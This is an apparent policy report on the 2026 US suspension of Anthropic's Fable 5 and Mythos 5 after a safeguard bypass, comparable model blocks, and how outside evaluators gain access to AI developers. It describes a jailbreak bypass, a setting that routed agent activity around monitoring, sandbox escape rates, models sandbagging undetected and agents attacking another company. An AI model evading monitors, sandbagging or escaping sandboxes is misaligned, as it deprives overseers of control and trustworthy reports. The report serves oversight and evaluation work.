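On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous capabilities.

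Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower bypass and reported it to the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

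The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused (Fortune, 2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

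According to the Axios timeline, those 90 minutes ran out almost three hours before the government issued the export order, although several later accounts treat them as the time Anthropic had to comply with it. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The telephone call was therefore developer engagement backed by a threat, and the government used its legal power when the threat failed.

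In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States because US export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios. The people newly barred by the order were therefore mainly those in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

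### The dispute over marginal risk

Nobody denied that Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards, but people disagreed about whether this gave an attacker anything that other models did not.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on that task could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the marginal risk from what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero, and taking Fable 5 offline left the same capability available in other models.

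Officials were worried instead about the capability of the underlying model. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, Amazon's examples mattered as a sign that the safeguards could fail, and the danger was what the model might do if someone got further past them. Tests of weaker models on Amazon's examples cannot settle how serious that danger is, because they show only how much capability had got past the safeguards so far.

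To settle the question, evaluators would need to know whether the bypass extended to capabilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic says it did not. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's evaluation centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce's letter contained no specifics to weigh against this. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass. The government's broader fear was reasonable, but it applied just as much on 9 June, when, according to a source close to Anthropic, the government let the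 release go ahead after several notifications and without objecting.

Security specialists mostly sided with the company. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that defenders needed the best tools available.

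The letter is good evidence of what practitioners thought, but it does not measure harm to defenders. Some of its critics also opposed the order. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer complained that certain signatories had earlier presented Mythos's offensive abilities as a threat and were now playing them down. Korman said the letter's statements contradicted each other. Its argument is in tension with itself, since a model that adds little for attackers because others are nearly as good should, for the same reason, add little for defenders. The signatories could reply that attackers ignore bans and defenders obey them, but that point is strongest when the banned model is much better than the alternatives.

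### How access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a letter described in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 named American companies and agencies, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The same day, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested.

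The letter restored access to Mythos 5, the less guarded model, first and did not mention Fable 5. This makes sense if the government's concern was who held the capability, since it knew the names on its list and knew nothing about Fable 5's users. The letter also based access on a user's employer instead of nationality, which was a better test. A foreign engineer at an approved company could now use Mythos 5, while an American at an unlisted one could not. European officials and other US allies still had no date for access and were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

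Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to the Atlantic Council commentary, the terms in Lutnick's letter were that Anthropic would look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic separately promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

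Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It accepted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is marginal risk. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale in May, they would at least have been debating the same question on 12 June.

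### What the order changed

The order removed both models. Even the organisations that got Mythos 5 back first went without it for two weeks. Anthropic's other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview, so Glasswing members probably used that slightly older model instead.

The order probably also hastened the new classifier. Amazon had reported the bypass to Anthropic before the government acted, so Anthropic might have made some fix anyway. But Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor and the behaviour it unlocked as routine defensive work, so it probably would not have chosen to block so much harmless coding so quickly. The commitments to the government are harder to attribute to the order, because Anthropic had worked with federal evaluators for nearly two years and describes some of its promises as a continuation of that work.

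None of this shows that the order prevented an attack. If would-be attackers could have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the order denied them, for nineteen days, any capabilities the model had beyond the next best one. That benefit could be large if they could have achieved a serious bypass, and negligible if the only one available was Amazon's. The government has published nothing that would help an outsider judge which was the case.

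Many of the alleged drawbacks are just as uncertain. Critics said the order would drive users to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many developers' models, had all been Chinese the week before. But demand for Chinese models there had overtaken demand for American ones before the order, so the order cannot have caused their lead.

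While the order was in force, FutureSearch forecast that it would make Anthropic's planned stock market listing less likely to happen before 21 May 2027, cutting its estimate of the chance from about 88% to about 78%. Legion, the legal technology company that sued, said that losing access had significantly affected its business, but a plaintiff's allegation is weak evidence until a court has tested it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would cost money, but the firm did not measure how much.

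### The measured cost to programmers

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), a preprint, gives the most careful estimate. It treats the shutdown as a natural experiment, since Washington set the dates and the programmers who lost Fable 5 did not choose when to switch.

Hua used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A programmer there proposes a change as a "pull request", and merging the request adds the change to the project. Anthropic's coding tool often adds a line to the request naming the model it used. From these lines, Hua identified 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

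The outcome was the share of requests merged within seven days. Comparing Fable 5 users only with themselves would confuse the shutdown with anything else that changed in late June, so Hua used a method called difference-in-differences. In outline, it calculates

> effect = (change in the Fable 5 group's merge rate) − (change in the comparison group's merge rate over the same dates)

where each change runs from the shutdown to the periods with access on either side of it. The method works if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the shutdown. In the weeks before Fable 5's release, when neither group had the model, their merge rates were similar (92.7% and 91.5%).

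Fable 5 users switched away from the model almost completely during the shutdown. They named it in 82.3% of their requests before the shutdown and in 0.9% during it, when they named Opus 4.8 in 74.6%. Their merge rate hardly changed. Access to Fable 5 raised it by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers did not slow down either, opening 4.8 requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards.

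Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from −0.1 to +3.7 points. Only one, at +3.6, was statistically significant, and one such result is not surprising among that many analyses. Hua also studied five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, covering 1,208 developers, and found no rise in merging after them either.

The estimate has two main weaknesses. More than nine in ten requests were already being merged, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. And in a sample of 2,019 requests, 95% were merged by the programmer who opened them, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that a programmer was satisfied, but it is little evidence of whether the code was good or how long it took. Hua also tested a measure with more room to increase, the share of requests merged within an hour, and found no change, though the interval was wide, at about six points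 either way.

The finding covers only people writing public code who could switch the same day to a model scoring 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. It provides little evidence about how the shutdown affected security teams that lost Mythos 5 or companies that had built a product around Fable 5. For ordinary programming, though, it is strong evidence against claims of a large loss. It also suggests that the harm from withdrawing a model generally depends on how good the next best one is.

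After access returned, the developers named Fable 5 in only 26.9% of their requests. The order may have deterred them, but Anthropic also began charging many subscribers separately for Fable 5 on 8 July, and the new classifier interrupted more coding work.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023 deprived users of more, because far fewer substitutes existed at the time. To satisfy the privacy regulator, OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a form for Europeans to object to their data being used in training, and an age check for Italian users by the time it restored the service on 28 April.

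Several teams used Italy's block to estimate what ChatGPT was worth to the people who lost it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared internet use in Italy with that in a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had matched it before the block. They found significant increases in Italians' use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and in searches for other ways round the restriction. Their main explanation for the quick recovery is that users evaded the block.

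Their larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Hua summarises the result for experienced developers as no change in overall output. Bonabi and colleagues, in *Beyond Code* (2025), compared about 88,000 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%.

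These results do not fully agree. The 50% drop rests on two days of data and the smallest sample, and the same authors did not find so large a loss with more data. A fall of several per cent is more believable, though even the direction of the effect is uncertain for beginners. All three studies also measure the effect of a block that users could evade. If many Italians kept using ChatGPT through Tor or a private network, losing access completely would have caused a larger drop.

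Investors seemed to see a much larger loss. Bertomeu and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology returned about 9% less during the block than those of less exposed firms. Four weeks without a chatbot cannot explain a gap that large, because 9% of the value of a firm valued at fifteen times its annual profit is more than a year's profit. Investors may have feared a long period of hostile regulation, or something else may have affected the exposed firms that month. The study is evidence that a sudden restriction can unsettle markets, but it is a poor guide to lost output.

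### The blocks of Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines within days. All three had restored access by early February, after receiving assurances about safeguards.

On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, and that it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

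The blocks cannot have caused the first step, which came a day before the earliest of them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is a more likely cause, since it had contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by the 9th. The second step came four days after Indonesia's block, but Ofcom had opened a formal investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general announced another on the 14th. So many governments acted in the same week that timing is not enough to separate their effects. The blocks probably added to the pressure, but Britain and California could threaten the company with heavy penalties, while the countries that blocked Grok could mainly deny it users. X's announcement shows only that the company changed its rules. Measuring the effect on victims would require a count of such images before and after, including those made with Grok's separate app and website.

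### The cases side by side

The table gives only measured effects and costs, so an empty result means evidence is missing, not that the effect was zero.

| Case | Duration | People affected | Measured effect | Measured cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, limited to Glasswing members | From April 2026 | Everyone outside about 200 organisations | Old flaws found; no measure of attacks prevented | None | Weak on both effect and cost |
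| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US export order | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | All users; Anthropic speaks of hundreds of millions | Use of Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9% of requests in Hua's sample; new classifier blocks over 99% of uses of one technique; no measure of attacks prevented | Merge rate lower by 1.4 points (between 4.3 lower and 1.4 higher) | Good on cost for public coding; weak on safety |
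| ChatGPT, Italian privacy block | About four weeks in 2023 | Users in Italy | Privacy changes before the service returned; more use of circumvention tools | From a two-day fall of about 50% in programmers' output to a brief gain for beginners; returns about 9% lower for exposed firms | Moderate on cost, with conflicting results; good on product changes |
| Grok, blocks in three Asian countries | From about a week to three weeks in early 2026 | Users in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | New limits on image editing within days, during parallel investigations | None | Good on timing; weak on cause |

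## Giving evaluators access: levels, terms and procedure

During the Fable 5 dispute, the government and Anthropic both made claims about what the model could do, and outsiders could check very few of them. Evaluation access can let outsiders check such claims. Evaluators' findings depend mostly on how much access they get inside the company, and the terms they accept in exchange govern what they can share with everyone else.

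### Four levels of access

The shallowest level is querying the released model through an ordinary account or an API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. GAO's investigators worked at this level. Such tests show what a customer can get from the model while its safeguards are running. If the model fails at a dangerous task, though, they can't show whether it lacked the ability or declined to use it. The developer reveals almost nothing new, because its customers have the same access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have typically tested models over an API, in some cases before release. Testing before release also exposes an unannounced product.

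A developer can go further and give evaluators a version with its safeguards off. METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, have tested such versions. If a model that never refuses cannot complete an attack, customers who also have to get past refusals are unlikely to manage it. Someone who stole the weights could also retrain the model, so evaluators need permission to retrain it if they want to find out what a thief would gain. Testing the unguarded version does not show how well the safeguards work or how the company uses the model internally. This access reveals little about how the developer built the model, but it gives outsiders a dangerous tool that anyone who stole an evaluator's login could also use.

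Evaluators who inspect internals and documents see more of how the developer reached its conclusions. Internals include the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought) and the checkpoints, or intermediate versions, that the developer saves during training. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. With this access, evaluators can judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. They can also find behaviour that appeared during training and might not be visible in the finished model. For example, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. Evaluators can't tell whether the documents accurately describe the systems now running. This access also exposes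 the developer's training methods, which would be very valuable to a competitor.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and records, usually while working in its offices. Only this level lets them test live internal systems directly. At Anthropic, for example, METR found that changing a single setting could route an AI agent's activity around the company's monitoring, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of the infrastructure. Embedded evaluators may still be misled if employees censor themselves, and their findings go out of date as systems change. They also learn the most secrets, including some they overhear. But because the sensitive material stays on company machines, an embedded assessment can be safer than sending it to an evaluator over the internet.

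Evaluators therefore do not always need the deepest access. For example, a government worried about customers misusing a chatbot can learn most of what it needs by testing the model with and without safeguards.

### One evaluation, from scope to escalation

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a developer's internal AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, could break into another company's systems before anyone at the developer stopped them. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, set out seven design questions that the evaluators and developer would have to answer, covering scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms, disclosure and escalation.

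They start by agreeing the **scope**. For internal use of AI, Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least monitoring, security controls and alignment. Monitoring is the easiest to assess because evaluators have already tried assessing it, but the findings go out of date quickly. Security controls, such as the sandboxes that isolate agents from the internet, matter when monitoring fails. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial assessment of these controls, and details of their configuration are sensitive. Assessing alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, could catch a problem at its source, but it requires access to the training process and expertise comparable to that of the developer's senior researchers. For the question about break-ins, monitoring and security controls are the obvious place to start.

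The next step is the **contract**, which should give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments and require the developer to explain any refusal of further requests. If the parties leave this until later, the developer can restrict access just as the findings become uncomfortable. The contract should also settle how evaluators handle confidential information, which conflicts of interest they must disclose, and what happens if a court demands their notes. A "safe harbour" clause, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, gives evaluators one less reason to hold back. However, detailed terms take time to negotiate, and overly strict security rules can prevent an evaluator from following up something unexpected.

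The developer then sets up **secure access**, typically with company laptops, activity logs and limits on what leaves the building. Evaluators can gather information from three sources:

- **Infrastructure.** Direct tests find flaws that nobody has written down, but they can set off false alarms or disrupt real work.
- **Staff.** Employees know how systems work in practice and where the gaps are. They may also withhold things, or reveal secrets outside the scope.
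- **Documents.** Incident logs and past test results let evaluators check the developer's claims and decide what to test next. Lawyers may need to review the files first, which slows the work.

Most assessments need all three, because a mismatch between what a document describes and what an engineer demonstrates is often the best lead.

To draw out the model's full capability, evaluators give a version without safeguards good tools, clear instructions to escape and many attempts. They need many attempts because a small number can easily miss a rare escape. If an agent can escape its sandbox on 2% of tries, ten tries will miss this about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and it takes about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape. A developer whose agents had the same opportunity 1,000 times a day could expect about 20 escapes a day. Evaluators also need to check that the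 model isn't deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that its Astra model could do this on tests when told to, without being caught even by monitors built to detect it.

In the **analysis**, the evaluators combine their results. A monitor prevents harm only if it covers the agent's activity, recognises that the activity is harmful, and gets a warning to someone who can act in time. Suppose these happen 90%, 80% and 75% of the time respectively, with each rate measured among the cases that passed the step before. Then

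> share of harmful actions stopped = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54

so almost half get through, although each figure looks respectable on its own. If agents can choose activities that the monitor does not cover, the true share will be lower still. The evaluators would then multiply the remaining 46% by how often agents attempt harm, which is the hardest number to estimate.

The developer reviews the draft for factual errors and asks for redactions. It may also supply new evidence, and the published version could then hide how weak the original case was. METR dealt with this in its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report by publishing both its original review and an updated one, and it recommended that readers refer to the original (METR, 2026).

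The parties should agree in advance what triggers the assessment, how long it lasts, and how publication and escalation will be handled. The table summarises the options that Charnock and colleagues discuss.

| Question | Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed | Predictable cost, so easier to agree | Time may run out before the evaluators have answers |
| | Flexible | Room to pursue unexpected findings | Unpredictable cost; disputes over when to stop |
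| | Continuous | No gaps; evaluators know the systems and can check repairs | Needs permanent staff; evaluators may grow too close to their hosts |
| Timing, if not continuous | Ad hoc | Easy to arrange; suits pilots | Developer may invite evaluators only when it expects good results |
| | Periodic | Results are comparable over time | Developer can prepare; may miss the moment of greatest risk |
| | After set events | Puts scrutiny where risk has changed | Relies on the developer to report the event; may come after the harm |
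| | Unannounced | Shows normal conditions | Costly to arrange; developers may not agree |
| Publication | Nothing | Least exposure of secrets | No public accountability |
| | Statement that a review took place | Little exposure; confirms that somebody looked | May reassure people without reason |
| | Summary | Gives findings with less work and risk | Readers can't judge the evidence |
| | Detailed report | Readers can check the reasoning | More to redact, so more delay |
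| Escalation | No procedure | Nothing new to set up | Serious findings may lead nowhere |
| | Senior safety employee | Clear responsibility | May lack authority or play findings down |
| | Board or similar body | Can overrule managers | Works only if independent and powerful enough |
| | Government | Can compel action | Legal risk may deter volunteers |

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and escalation to a senior safety employee and then the board. The case for continuous assessment is strong where systems change weekly. Fixed periods have proved too short even for a narrow investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the agents that attacked the software company Hugging Face, but needed six.

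Their starting point for escalation is too cautious for a government's purposes. They would add a route to government as embedded assessments mature, because developers may not volunteer for them if that route exists from the start. An official deciding whether to restrict a model gains nothing from a warning that reaches only the company's board. If a government helps to arrange an assessment, it should insist at the outset on being told about imminent dangers, and leave lesser findings to the company.

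### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests what a model can or will do. An auditor compares a company's claims and conduct with a standard, which may be a law or the company's own safety policy. A company with a dangerous model can therefore pass an audit if its policy is weak, and a company with a harmless model can fail one if it skipped tests it had promised.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a form of audit that includes both. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims, using confidential information, and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. To indicate how far a reader can rely on the result, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

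- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice that existed in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risk across the company. The paper recommends it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
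- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Assurance is different from access. An evaluator who spends three weeks at a company examining one monitoring system has deep access, but can give little assurance about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that the conclusions lapse automatically when, for example, the developer changes the model. This is a good idea for governments to copy, since officials may otherwise rely on a report about a system that no longer exists.

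### What the law provides

The American centre relies on voluntary agreements for access. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover other frontier developers. The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. The British institute depends on voluntary access too, since no British statute obliges a developer to hand over a model. Officials can arrange voluntary access quickly, and developers have a reason to explain what the testers are seeing. But a developer is probably most tempted to withdraw access when the results would be worst.

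Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice* agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own testing. They are exempt if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The second exemption may matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work. The developer chooses the evaluator. A company that has not signed the Code can try to show compliance with the AI Act in some other way.

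The European Commission's power under Article 92 of the Act is much stronger. Once one of the article's conditions is met, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A provider that refuses faces the same maximum fine as one that defies a recall request. Of the legal bases described here, only this one lets a public authority both choose the evaluator and require access. Its main weakness is that the unit that would do the work is small, which limits its capacity.

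Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. From 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to conduct an "independent audit of compliance" with the law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework without testing the model. The audit is still useful, because a government cannot rely on a company's framework if nobody checks that the company follows it. But it would give officials very little information about whether the developer's next model can attack a power grid.

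### The pledges to host embedded evaluators

None of the laws described so far requires embedded assessment, so the practice has developed through pilots and promises. In March 2026, METR published an account of the first pilot, in which a single employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. The six-day investigation at OpenAI followed in July and August.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment.

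Anthropic has done the most since. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

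Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture's AI business and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

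One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour, according to METR's *Updates* page (22 October). The exercise was bigger than Anthropic's first pilot, but it was still temporary, and METR's list of its work, which runs to 5 November, includes no standing team at OpenAI.

### Who chooses, who pays and who may redact

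According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models must have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic's own lowest tier does not meet the last one.

Anthropic also compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. NDTV reports that experts have criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for choosing their own evaluators. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to write a critical report if doing so could end its access. Brundage and colleagues would limit this pressure with standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Having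 a public body appoint the evaluators would reduce the pressure further.

Payment creates a similar pressure. METR is funded by donations. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies have given it model access and tokens (credits for using their models). Relying on donations is better than taking a fee from the company under review, but it would be hard to extend to every developer because donors may lose interest and commercial evaluators need to be paid. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators. For instance, a government could collect a fee from developers and pay the evaluators itself.

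Evaluators can also lose their independence gradually by working beside the same developer's staff for months. Rotation helps, as do cooling-off periods before evaluators may join a company they assessed, but both are hard to apply when so few people are qualified. METR, for example, says it assesses several developers, partners with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Alternatively, colleagues who are not embedded with the developer can review the findings from time to time.

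The rules on redaction have varied from one assessment to the next:

| Assessment | What the developer could control |
|---|---|
| METR's pilot report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Which confidential evidence became public; no control over the text |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
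| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto |

Under the October terms, METR may also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the redacted passage contained. This is the most valuable clause in the arrangement because it lets readers learn whether someone who has seen the redacted text objects to its removal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) included a similar general statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

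Such terms required some negotiation. Days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access.

### Secrecy, liability and delay

Developers' most serious objection is that evaluators will leak secrets. The information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk, so better-drafted access terms can't fully remove the conflict. Evaluators can also be hacked. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

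The risk that evaluators will leak developers' secrets is manageable. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and limits which of its staff know what. After the first exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) shared a redacted version of its 26-page report with only some of its own staff. Working on site with company laptops reduces the risk further. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strict enough cooling-off periods, an embedded evaluator could be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an ordinary employee, who may be free to take a job there. The concern is stronger when governments collect such material centrally, because a federal store of sensitive model details would be a target, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

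Concerns about liability are harder to address. Evaluators may uncover something unlawful or embarrassing, and a court may order them to hand over what they wrote. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can require evaluators to warn the developer of such an order and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but it can't override the court. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would provide no assurance. They also observe that a voluntary system exposes only the companies that take part, which is a good reason to make assessment compulsory rather than abandon it.

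The complaint about delay is the weakest of the three. Evaluators take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, but much of the preparation resembles what a company does for any new employee, and standard contracts would shorten the negotiations. Tests on training checkpoints can run during training without delaying a release. The shortage of evaluators is a more serious constraint, since anyone METR stations inside one company cannot test another company's model before launch.

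## What evaluations have found, missed and cost

Qualified evaluators are scarce, so it matters whether their work changes anything. In 2026 they found previously unknown weaknesses inside two companies and recorded a steep rise in models' ability to break into computer networks. Companies and governments mostly responded with repairs and warnings. Some tests also went wrong and affected organisations that were not involved.

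### Weaknesses in companies' monitoring

In its three-week pilot at Anthropic, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring of internal AI agents, although only one employee did the work. Anthropic has since patched some of them. METR and Redwood Research also found previously unknown weaknesses in a later exercise at OpenAI, but METR's October summary does not mention any repairs.

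These findings show that the companies' own staff had missed things, but not how much remains to be found. A single evaluator can't estimate that. Two evaluators who work separately can, by comparing their lists:

> estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both

If two evaluators each find six weaknesses and three are the same, the estimated total is twelve. Together they have found nine, so about three remain. The true total is probably higher, because both evaluators will tend to find the easy ones.

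### AISI's network tests

AISI tests models' hacking skill with 95 short tasks and with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert-level short tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%.

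In April, AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step break-in at a company with weak defences. AISI reported that the model had improved significantly on multi-step attacks. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete such an attack, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, so it shows that GPT-5.5 can do this but not how reliably.

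Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from the day it announced the model, and there is no documented case of Anthropic or a government changing a decision because of AISI's result. AISI responded by building harder ranges.

In July AISI also found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This finding supports the security specialists who opposed the Fable 5 order, arguing that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. It also gives officials a rough idea of how long restricting one company's model can keep a capability scarce.

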